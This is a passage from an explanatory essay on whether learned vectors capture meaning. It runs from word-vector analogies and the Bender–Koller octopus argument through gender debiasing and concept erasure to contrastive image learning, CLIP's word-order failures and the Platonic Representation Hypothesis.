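Korchinski and colleagues turned this suggestion into an exactly solvable model. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear near that word. The co-occurrence ratio of two words is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. The best vectors for such a co-occurrence table are also sums. Changing "masculine" to "feminine" therefore shifts the vector for "king" by the same amount as the vector for "man", which produces the analogy.

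The model also explains why deletion does so little damage. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. Blanking every pair of words that differ only in gender changes 256 of those cells. The other 65,280 still reflect gender, since "king" and "queen" still differ in how often they occur with other words. As the vocabulary grows, the main patterns in the table grow in proportion to the number of words, while the damage grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number. Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding cells in a table from Wikipedia and likewise found little loss. They admit that the model simplifies a great deal. For instance, a word like "bank" has several meanings, so no single list of attributes can describe it.

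Some properties come in degrees, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the theory to these. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depended on nothing else, the best two-number summary of the months would place month $m$ at

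$$(\cos 30m^\circ,\ \sin 30m^\circ),$$

up to a change of scale and a rotation. The twelve months would lie on a circle like the hours on a clock, and in real word vectors they more or less do. Years of history form an open curve instead, because history doesn't wrap around, and a linear probe can read the date off it.

Karkada and colleagues also blanked every entry for a pair of months in a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, and vectors of 1,000 numbers still placed the months in the right order around the circle. (They left out May, presumably because it is also a verb.) The information came from seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", "beach" does the reverse, and a handful of such words is enough to recover the order. The order can't be recovered from the number words "one" to "seventeen", because they have no season.

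Language models represent months and colours in similar circles, which Karkada and colleagues describe as "a form of perceptual grounding". That phrase seems too strong. The vectors do capture the year's circular structure, but when co-occurrence depends only on the distance between months, the circle has no starting point and could equally well run backwards. Replacing every word with a code would leave the circle unchanged, and nobody could tell from the circle alone whether its points were months or hours.

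### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this sort of worry into an argument against the claim that language models learn meaning. It has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough signal for anyone to work out the relation.

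Bender and Koller (2020) conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding, in their account, is working out $i$ from $e$.

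They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things, and A is satisfied only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to, so it can't help.

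Bender and Koller give a cleaner example, in which a model is trained on any amount of English text and, separately, on a large set of photographs, with nothing linking the two. The model is then shown a photograph and asked how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They agree that this test is unfair, and argue that it is unfair because nothing in the training data connects the word "dog" with dogs.

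### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They defend a conceptual-role theory, in which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Many words have meaning without referring to anything, and a person can use "uncle" correctly by knowing how it relates to "parent" and "brother". If such relations make up much of meaning, a model could learn much of it from text. To find out whether it has, one would have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because the training objective wouldn't show this.

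Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations between concepts are not enough to determine meaning. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, and something else has to pick out the one that fits the actual world. They make an exception for words like "and" and "but", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they connect other expressions.

The two sides are closer than they look. Bender and Koller grant that neural networks capture similarity of meaning, though they call it a weak reflection of actual meaning, while Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models capture important aspects of meaning. They disagree largely about how much of meaning a pattern of relations can supply. Such a pattern may supply most of the meaning of "uncle", but clearly not most of the meaning of "bear" when an actual bear is present.

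### Is the training data only form?

The octopus has more evidence than the story suggests. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a teaching note, asks students what it could infer if the messages differ between day and night, or follow the tides. Because the octopus lives in the same sea as the islands, it could match words to tides, and from there perhaps to the moon and stars. It would also need a preference for simple theories, since endless complicated ones would fit the messages equally well.

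The circle of months shows how little might be needed. Someone who has the circle without its labels can place them in 24 ways, since there are twelve rotations, each in two directions. Locating January leaves two, and then locating February leaves one. Some evidence suggests that language models can use such hints. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few colour words with their numerical colour codes. The model then produced good codes for other colour words.

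Bender and Koller can accept all this, because they exempt any data that include something besides form. Reading-comprehension tests are one example, since they contain information about how texts relate in meaning. Bender and Koller also allow that unit tests in computer code, which pair inputs with outputs, could teach a model what the code does. With these exemptions, their argument still applies to word2vec trained on plain text, but it doesn't straightforwardly apply to a modern chatbot, which has had further training on human ratings and often on images.

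Bender and Koller tested their prediction about the bear on GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, so failure at practical questions is no longer a usable test for the absence of meaning. The chatbots' success doesn't refute the conclusion about pure form, since most of them have had more than form to learn from.

### Grounding through history

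Coelho Mollo and Millière attack the third premise by asking how anything comes to be about anything. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find only more Chinese words in each definition, and would never learn what any of them refer to. The vector grounding problem is the same problem with vectors in place of symbols. People use "grounding" for five different things, including links from words to sensations, to other words and to databases, but only referential grounding, a link to the thing itself, solves this problem. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved, but also treats referential grounding as the relevant kind.

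On their account, a state inside a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing through some causal chain, and if it exists because selection or learning favoured it for carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible, as in other teleological theories.

Language models meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned the word from people who learned it from others who had dealt with it. A model trained on human writing is another link in that chain. This seems right, but Bender and Koller's story makes it easy to overlook. A and B's messages mention coconuts because there are coconuts on the islands.

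The second condition is harder to meet. Plain next-word prediction selects states for getting the next word right, which is a success within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely on fine-tuning, in which human raters rank a chatbot's answers partly for truthfulness, and training makes highly ranked answers more likely. States that help produce true answers persist because they track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière restated the case on the Brains Blog in 2026 and suggested, more tentatively, that prediction alone may suffice in narrow domains. Some models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game encode the position on the board, and those encodings affect the models' moves.

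A weakness of the argument from fine-tuning is that raters reward answers they believe, so a false answer that convinces them does as well in training as a true one. The states may have been selected for truth or for looking true to a hurried rater, and the theory needs a way to determine which. Coelho Mollo and Millière correctly note that a system can misrepresent often and still have the function of representing, but this doesn't establish what the function is.

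They also deny that pictures would solve the problem. If implants recorded everything millions of people see, hear and do, a model trained to predict the next few seconds of those recordings would link "dog" to the sight and sound of dogs. But it would still be predicting records that other creatures made. So photographs are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

### Carrying information and working by it

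Titus would still object. She distinguishes between a system that carries semantic information and one that works by means of it. Word2vec carries information about countries and nationalities, since arithmetic on its vectors can recover it. But her Functioning Criterion for semantic understanding also requires that the meanings of a system's states explain why it behaves as it does. Her rival explanation for both word vectors and chatbots is that people use words systematically, so word statistics correlate with meanings, and a system sensitive only to the statistics will produce output that looks meaningful.

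Titus's best example concerns a famous psychology question about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a 2017 study, Sudeep Bhatia found the same error in word vectors, where the average vector of Linda's description is closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". He took this as evidence that human judgement may work in a similar way. Titus replies that words like those in the description occur more often near "feminist", so the result doesn't require any grasp of what a feminist is.

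This is convincing in the Linda case. But always preferring the statistical explanation because it is simpler could make the Functioning Criterion very hard to meet, since everything a trained model does depends on statistics at some level. Besides appealing to simplicity, Titus regards interventions on a model's internal states as a promising way to settle the question, although she found the results available for language models weak. Cases like the board-game models could count against her. She also doubts that fine-tuning changed ChatGPT's internal workings in the relevant way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière directly disagree with her on this.

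### From words to user IDs

A streaming service's vector for a viewer raises a slightly different problem. The company's database links the vector to an account, so no theory of reference is needed to say whom it stands for. It is unclear, however, what the vector attributes to that person, for instance that she likes heist films or that she is a woman.

The testimony reply applies only to language. People who write about uranium pass on something about uranium, but Ana wasn't telling anyone anything when she watched a heist film. The causal chain is shorter than it is for most words, though, since her taste helped to cause the entry in the log. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning also applies only to language, because a click isn't an expression that Ana used to communicate an intent. By a similar argument, however, training on a log that contains only who watched what can't establish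 that a direction in the vectors is about gender.

The conceptual-role account of meaning transfers badly from words to viewers' vectors. A viewer's vector has neighbours, but the only inferences it supports are scores for films, and purchases of soup could have produced the same pattern of neighbours. English is a much richer network, and fewer other possible worlds would fit it.

The selection reply applies here almost unchanged, with training selecting vectors that predict what people watch. If the company also trained the vectors on survey answers about whether viewers enjoyed a film, they would acquire a standard of correctness concerning enjoyment. An auditor can check the training code to see whether it uses such answers. Titus's distinction also applies, so an auditor who successfully probes for gender has a reason to follow up with an intervention.

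### Removing gender from word vectors

The best-known attempt to edit word vectors had a practical aim. Tolga Bolukbasi and his co-authors, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of these differences. Call it $g$, scaled to length one. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its vector $w$ that lies along $g$:

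$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g.$$

The new vector has a dot product of exactly zero with $g$. They then adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally close to a neutral word such as "babysit". Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 analogies generated from the vectors to be gender stereotypes before the change, and 6% afterwards.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) how much gender information remained after the edit. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", excluding words gendered by definition. A clustering program with no gender labels sorted the edited vectors into two groups, which matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered the original lean of 4,000 others with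 about 89% accuracy. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to other words that had originally leaned that way.

The deletion experiments make this less surprising. Analogies survived the loss of their examples because traces of gender are spread over the whole vocabulary. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, removing one direction would nevertheless work perfectly, because every combination of attributes exists and gender varies independently of the rest. In real text it doesn't. Jobs that writers associate with women probably also share contexts to do with care, offices or low pay, and those contexts have directions of their own. (Analogies are also a poor way to measure the problem. If the scoring bars the words in the question, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can't get the answer "doctor".)

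### What concept erasure guarantees

Later methods remove more than one hand-picked direction. Shauli Ravfogel and his co-authors, in *Null It Out* (2020), train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove the direction it uses, train another on what remains, and repeat until linear classifiers fail. Nora Belrose and her co-authors, in *LEACE* (2023), do this in a single step. For a concept with two values, they give both groups the same average while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance.

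LEACE comes with a proof that, once the averages are equal, a linear classifier trained with an ordinary loss, as in logistic regression, can do no better than ignore the vector and always give the same probability. The proof doesn't extend to other ways of classifying. Suppose two men have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing, and logistic regression gives everyone a probability of one half. But multiplying each person's two numbers gives 1 for the men and −1 for the women, which identifies all four correctly. Even a linear rule can beat chance if someone chooses it for accuracy instead of by that loss. For example, calling a person a man when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 gets three of the four right.

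The guarantee also holds only for the data and labels that the engineers used. To erase gender from the vectors of a streaming service's viewers, they would need to know the gender of a good sample of viewers, which the company may not have recorded. Erasure may also remove useful information, since anything that correlates with gender will shift too. It changes the vectors but not the viewing log, so the next round of training can reintroduce gender. An auditor who accepts erasure as a remedy should ask the company to repeat it at every retraining, and should test the result with a nonlinear probe and with the recommendations themselves.

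## Photographs: the encoder keeps what two views share

Word vectors and viewer vectors come from pairs that people produced by writing sentences or choosing films. A folder of photographs contains no such pairs, so engineers make them with a program that randomly alters each photograph twice. From a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn, the program might make a blue-tinted crop of the dog's head and a mirrored grey crop of its back half. Researchers call each altered copy a view, and the two views serve as a positive pair for contrastive training.

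The program changed the colour and the direction the dog is facing at random, so neither helps to match these two views. Fur and grass may help, since both views probably contain some. After training on millions of pairs, the vectors will have lost much of the information that the program keeps changing. By choosing the alterations, engineers are therefore also deciding what information the vectors will lose, often before anyone knows what the vectors will be used for.

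### Choosing the co-occurrences

Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, show that several popular contrastive losses aim at the co-occurrence ratio familiar from films and words. For altered photographs, the joint frequency in that ratio is

$$p(a_1, a_2) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(a_1 \mid z)\,p(a_2 \mid z),$$

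where $z$ runs over the photographs and $p(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the program turns photograph $z$ into view $a$. The engineers choose that probability themselves.

Suppose there are four photographs, of a red car, a blue car, a red bird and a blue bird, and the program repaints each one red or blue at random. Either car photograph can produce both a red-car view and a blue-car view, so this pair has a frequency of 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Each view makes up a quarter of all views, so chance would give 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the ratio is 2. The ratio is also 2 for two red-car views, and 0 for a car and a bird. The red-car and blue-car views therefore have the same ideal scores with everything, so the scores don't record colour. If the program instead cropped each photograph so tightly that only a patch of colour remained, the red car and the red bird would have identical scores,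 and the vectors would record colour but not whether the photograph showed a car or a bird.

Johnson and his co-authors prove that, among vectors with the same number of dimensions, those built from these ratios give the smallest worst-case error for linear predictions of any property that changes little between two views of one photograph. In the repainting example, this guarantee covers "car or bird", which never changes, but not "red or blue", which changes half the time.

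### A digit on a background

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tested this with videos in which a handwritten digit moves across a photograph. The first view was a sequence of frames from one video. The second was a single image that they composed to share with the video only the digit, its position, the background, or some combination of these. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe for each property.

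| What the two views shared | Wrong digit | Wrong type of background | Error in position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

There are ten digits, so random guesses are wrong about 90% of the time. When the views share only the background, the vectors capture very little about the digit, even though it is clearly visible in every frame.

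The last two rows are more surprising, because the views share the digit again and the vectors still don't capture it. Tian and colleagues suggest that the encoder can use the background as a shortcut because it contains the most information. This seems right, since a background photograph singles out the true partner from almost any batch, while a digit rules out only about nine candidates in ten. Once the background has identified the partner, the encoder gains little from encoding the digit too. So the encoder will probably lose a property that the views don't share, and it may also lose one that they do.

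### What the theorems guarantee

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that contrastive training can recover the hidden factors behind a picture, such as an object's position or the angle of the light. The proof relies on four main assumptions: the factors are spread evenly over a sphere; the two views in a pair usually have similar factors, although any factor may differ; different factors always give different pictures; and the encoder is flexible enough and training reaches the optimum with unlimited random alternatives.

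More precisely, if the first view has factors $z$, the probability that the second has factors $\tilde z$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa z \cdot \tilde z}$, where $\kappa$ sets how similar the two tend to be. All factor values are equally common, so the log ratio is $\kappa\, z \cdot \tilde z$ plus a constant. Training fits the scores to the log ratio. If $h(z)$ is the vector for a picture with factors $z$, and all vectors have a suitable fixed length, the optimum is

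$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau \;=\; \kappa\, z \cdot \tilde z$$

for every pair. Only a rotation or reflection, with an overall change of scale, keeps all the dot products in proportion. The vectors are therefore the true factors, up to the same freedom to rotate that film vectors have. In simulations with ten factors, a linear regression on the vectors explained over 99% of the variation in the factors, and at least 98% in tests that broke one or more of the statistical assumptions. It did much worse when pictures in general resembled each other more than two views of the same picture did.

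But alterations to real photographs don't change everything, since no crop turns a dog into a bus. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into content, which is always the same in both views, and style, which may change. They study an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

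where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are two views and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the vectors spread out. Contrastive training with many random alternatives approximates this objective. If the vectors depended on style, two views of one photograph would get different vectors and the first term would grow. If they left out some of the content, they could spread out further by including it. At the optimum the vectors therefore contain the content and nothing else, up to an invertible transformation.

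"Invertible" means that someone could in principle recover the content from the vector, but the encoding may not preserve distances. For example, the vector might hold the cube of a number instead of the number itself, so the theorem doesn't justify reading a cosine as a degree of likeness. The proof requires that the picture-making process is smooth and invertible, that every combination of factors can occur, that each style factor sometimes changes, and that the engineers know the number of content factors.

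### "Content" is whatever the alterations leave alone

In this theorem, "content" means what the two views share, regardless of what a viewer thinks the picture is about. If the program distorts colours, a dog's coat colour is style, even for a breeder who cares mainly about coat colour. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for collections of unpaired pictures, where content is what the collections have in common. Given one collection of men's faces and one of women's, facial expression is content and the features specific to men or women are style. If someone sorted the same faces into smiling and serious, expression would probably become style and the features specific to men or women would become content.

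The paper by von Kügelgen and colleagues makes this point and urges particular care with medical images, where traces of which hospital made the image could count as content. It also uses computer-drawn scenes with seven kinds of object to test how well the theory predicts the effects of ordinary alterations. A score of 1 in the table means perfect prediction from the vectors. The scores for the kind of object are presumably accuracies, since guessing among seven kinds gives 0.14.

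| Alteration | Kind of object | Object's hue | Background's hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

None of these alterations changes the kind of object, so in theory the embedding should preserve that information in every row. With small crops alone, the information disappears completely, because the background's hue is enough to match the views. The same thing happened in the digit experiment. The usual combination of crops and colour distortion works here because it removes this easier cue. The theorem describes an ideal optimum, and von Kügelgen and colleagues admit that real alterations break some of its assumptions.

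Training for longer doesn't necessarily help either. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, tracked the training of a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture instead of matching pairs. Its accuracy kept rising on ordinary photographs, but on the same photographs repainted in other styles it peaked partway through training and then fell.

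Changing a property at random during training also doesn't guarantee removing it from the vectors. In a simulation where style was independent of content, the vectors explained 7% of the variation in style. When style depended on content, they explained 80%, because the style could then be predicted from the content. Engineers who hope to hide a sensitive property this way therefore face much the same problem as those who remove a gender direction from word vectors.

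### When the loss is not enough

Zimmermann and colleagues recover both the factors and the distances between them, but their result requires every factor to vary between views. Under nearly all real alterations, some factors stay fixed. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that in this case some distorted arrangement of the vectors has a strictly lower loss than any faithful one.

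Suppose two views of the same photograph have factors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which share only the first number. Their dot product is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. If the encoder halves the second number and rescales both vectors to length one, they become (0.83, 0.55) and (0.83, −0.55), and their dot product rises to 0.38. A higher dot product for a positive pair lowers the loss. The vectors are also less evenly spread, which raises the loss, but if the second number shrinks by a small enough amount, the loss still falls overall. So training enlarges the factors that the views share and shrinks the others.

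In their simulations, the researchers used points on an ordinary sphere as the true factors and turned them into data in five ways. When all the factors varied, a linear regression on the vectors explained at least 99% of the variation. When the two views always shared one coordinate, the figure fell to between 5% and 25% for four of the five, and to 72% for the fifth, with large differences between runs. The theory of content and style predicts some of this drop, since training should discard the coordinates that change. But if the score is an average over the three coordinates, keeping the shared one intact would by itself give about 33%, so its geometry seems to have been distorted too.

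Zaliaduonis and colleagues tried two remedies. When they drew the random alternatives only from points with the same shared coordinate, the score was between 60% and 65%. When they used an encoder designed to reverse the way the data were made, it was at least 88%, but nobody has such an encoder for photographs. The nearest practical equivalent is a network whose design suits images. On small photographs, convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together, beat two more general designs, and by a wider margin when the alterations were less varied. An auditor therefore needs to know which network the engineers used, as well as the loss and the list of alterations.

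### Captions as the second view

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, replaces the second altered copy of an image with text. Its positive pairs are images from the web and the text that came with them. One encoder handles the images and another handles the text, and the random alternatives for an image are the other captions in the batch. A caption and its photograph usually share little except what the photograph shows. Captions seldom mention lighting or camera angle, so training on these pairs looks like a good way to get vectors that capture what a picture is about.

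Whether a single word is enough to match a photograph to its caption depends on the other captions in the batch. If those are about a boat, a birthday cake and a football match, the word "horse" is enough to pick out "the horse is eating the grass". The model doesn't have to encode whether the horse or the grass is eating.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a test called ARO with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model sees a photograph and must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, it chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 63% on the first and 62% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The model also had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions,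 where guessing gives 20%. CLIP scored 46% on one collection of photographs and 59% on another.

Ordinary evaluations had not revealed this. When the researchers shuffled the words in every caption of two standard image-search tests, most models still found the right pictures almost as often. Performance also dropped only slightly when the researchers cut each image into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces.

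*Winoground* (2022) uses a stricter format. Each case has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, and a model passes only if it matches every picture and caption correctly. On a small subset where both pictures came from the same series, people passed 91% of cases and CLIP passed none.

### Do the failures persist?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried to fix this by training CLIP further on batches that each included similar photographs and captions with words swapped. With the resulting model, NegCLIP, scores rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes, and from 46% to 86% on the first word-order test.

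These gains are probably inflated. A model could learn to reject "the grass is eating the horse" because the sentence is strange, without using the picture. For this reason, later tests such as SugarCrepe use more plausible wrong captions. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that training on swapped captions often harms performance on natural data, and that models trained this way do considerably worse on a successor test, SugarCrepe++.

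Progress since then has been uneven. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports improving on CLIP by 21.9% on ARO's word order and 14.4% on relations, but only 5.8% on attributes. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compared sixteen models on several tests of this kind, including ARO, SugarCrepe and Winoground. The best model averaged 57.8% at choosing captions for images, 5.8 points above CLIP.

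In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues tested seven models, from an open version of CLIP to the large and recent Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The wrong captions change one detail, such as describing a dark brown sofa as white, so the test measures whether a model detects a false detail, not whether it can distinguish who did what to whom. Each additional attribute in a caption lowered the models' accuracy at rejecting a wrong one by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. NegCLIP showed the same decline.

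Adding objects to a caption usually made wrong attributes no harder to reject, and often easier, so dilution of a single wrong word in a longer caption can't fully explain the decline. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the models may have limited room for several details of the same type. To test whether combining details was the difficulty, they also split each caption into single statements. Most models did better on the separate statements, but the difference accounted for only part of the decline.

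It is less clear where the information about who does what gets lost. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) places the failure in the comparison between image and text, not within either one. *TIE* (2026) found that standard similarity measures on the final vectors of CLIP's text encoder don't clearly show which adjective belongs to which noun, although the encoder's first layer contains a modest signal of it. Both findings can hold because a vector can contain information in a form that cosine similarity misses. A company could therefore truthfully report that a probe finds word order in its vectors, even though its image search ignores word order.

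These results concern models that compare vectors, and they don't carry over directly to chatbots that take images as input. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for a related error in such chatbots, where the model locates the right object but reports a neighbouring object's attribute.

### Meaning or richer agreement?

Unlike a crop, a caption can be false of a photograph, which provides a standard of error that people would recognise. Captions also link the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, a link that Bender and Koller's example left out.

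But CLIP's training rewards the caption that came with the photograph, whether or not it is true. If someone posted a wedding picture with the caption "Best day ever", training counts that caption as correct and counts "Two people cutting a cake", taken from a different wedding picture, as incorrect, even if it describes both pictures perfectly. Hardly anyone posts a picture with the caption "the grass is eating the horse", so ordinary training provides almost no information about how to score it.

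Captions seem to supply a richer kind of agreement, which captures only as much meaning as a model needs to tell competing captions apart. Telling web captions apart requires connecting the word "horse" with pictures of horses, but it seldom requires knowing which animal is chasing which. NegCLIP supports this reading, because the researchers kept the contrastive loss and mainly changed the competing examples, and the vectors then captured more about word order. If the competing captions were similar enough that only true captions could win, it might be hard to say what meaning the vectors still lacked, but the 2026 results suggest that current models are well short of that point.

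These errors can matter to the people depicted. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a case in which the image generator DALL-E was prompted for a disabled woman leading a meeting and drew a disabled person in the audience and a leader without a disability. When prompted for a blonde woman leading a meeting, it drew the blonde woman as the leader. An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can run the same comparison by changing one word of the prompt and checking which person in the image has the attribute.

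## Separately trained models: whether their agreement shows a shared meaning

CLIP can match pictures to words because OpenAI trained it on pictures and captions together. But an image model and a language model with no training examples in common can also arrange things in similar ways. If the image model puts photographs of dogs close to photographs of wolves, the language model will often put captions about dogs close to captions about wolves. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that models come to resemble each other because all their data comes from the same world. This may be the strongest argument that a model trained for statistical agreement captures more than statistical agreement.

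### The argument from a common world

The argument has four parts:

1. Better models arrange the same items more alike, even if one has seen only images and the other only text.
2. They do so because few arrangements work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find one of them, and training favours simple solutions.
3. Images and text share a pattern of co-occurrence, because the same events produced both.
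4. The arrangement that models are approaching is therefore a statistical model of the world.

Some evidence for convergence comes from a comparison of 78 image models. The models that solved more of a standard set of tasks resembled each other more. A second comparison used Wikipedia photographs and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text arranged the captions more like the way the image models arranged the photographs.

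The claim about co-occurrence has a short proof for an idealised world. Imagine a series of events, each of which produces one photograph and one caption that no other event produces. Suppose "dog" events and "lead" events happen close together in time four times as often as chance would predict. Then so do their photographs, and so do their captions. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.39 in all three cases, and contrastive training fits dot products to this logarithm. If $f$ gives the vector for a photograph $x$, $g$ gives the vector for a caption $y$, and $z$ is the event behind both, the best vectors satisfy

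$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) - c_X \;=\; \mathrm{PMI}(z_a, z_b) \;=\; g(y_a)\cdot g(y_b) - c_Y,$$

where $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are constants. The two models never meet, but their dot products match.

The proof holds only if events, photographs and captions correspond one to one. Suppose red and blue cars are equally common, but red cars appear near fire stations at six times the chance rate and blue cars at twice the chance rate. If people caption both as "a car", the text contains only the average, four times the chance rate, while the photographs preserve the difference between the colors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges this limit, with the example that no photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". It suggests that models will agree only to the extent that their data share information.

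A second gap is that the pairs in the proof are events that happen close together in time, whereas many image encoders train on altered copies of one photograph. Their co-occurrences therefore come from a program that engineers wrote, and the proof doesn't explain why those should match the co-occurrences in text. Images and text do seem to agree on colours. Arranging colours by how often they occur together in small photographs gives roughly the same layout as language models do, and both layouts resemble a standard map of how people perceive differences in colour.

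### Two ways to compare models

Two models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and each model's coordinates are arbitrary, so researchers compare the relations between items instead. One common measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, researchers list the $k$ closest items in each model and calculate the share that appears on both lists, then average that share over all items.

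Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the whole arrangement. They subtract the average vector, compute the dot product of every pair of items in each model, and take the cosine between the two tables of results. If $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are those tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three models each give nine photographs a single number.

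| Model | Three dogs | Three cars | Three birds | Nearest neighbours shared with A ($k=1$) | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 3 | 20, 21, 23 | 40, 41, 43 | | |
| B | 0, 1, 3 | 40, 41, 43 | 20, 21, 23 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0, 3, 1 | 20, 23, 21 | 40, 43, 41 | 0 | 0.99 |

Models A and B give every photograph the same nearest neighbour but differ on whether dogs are closer to cars or to birds. Models A and C place the groups identically, yet no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both. If we count two neighbours instead of one, the overlap between A and C rises from 0 to 1, because each photograph's two nearest neighbours are the other two photographs in its group.

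In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the overlap between language and image models rises to only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

### Subtracting what chance would give

Even unrelated models score above zero on both measures. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, random neighbour lists overlap by 10/1,023, or about 0.01. CKA's chance level depends on how many directions the vectors spread over. If both models' vectors vary equally in 200 directions, random pairing gives an average CKA of 200/1,023, or about 0.20, by a formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026). Larger models tend to have wider vectors, so their scores can rise without any real agreement. They also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so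 more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They randomly shuffled the captions across the photographs, repeated the whole analysis for each shuffle, including the search over layers, and found the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. They then replaced each real score $s$ with $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or with zero if $s$ was below $\tau$.

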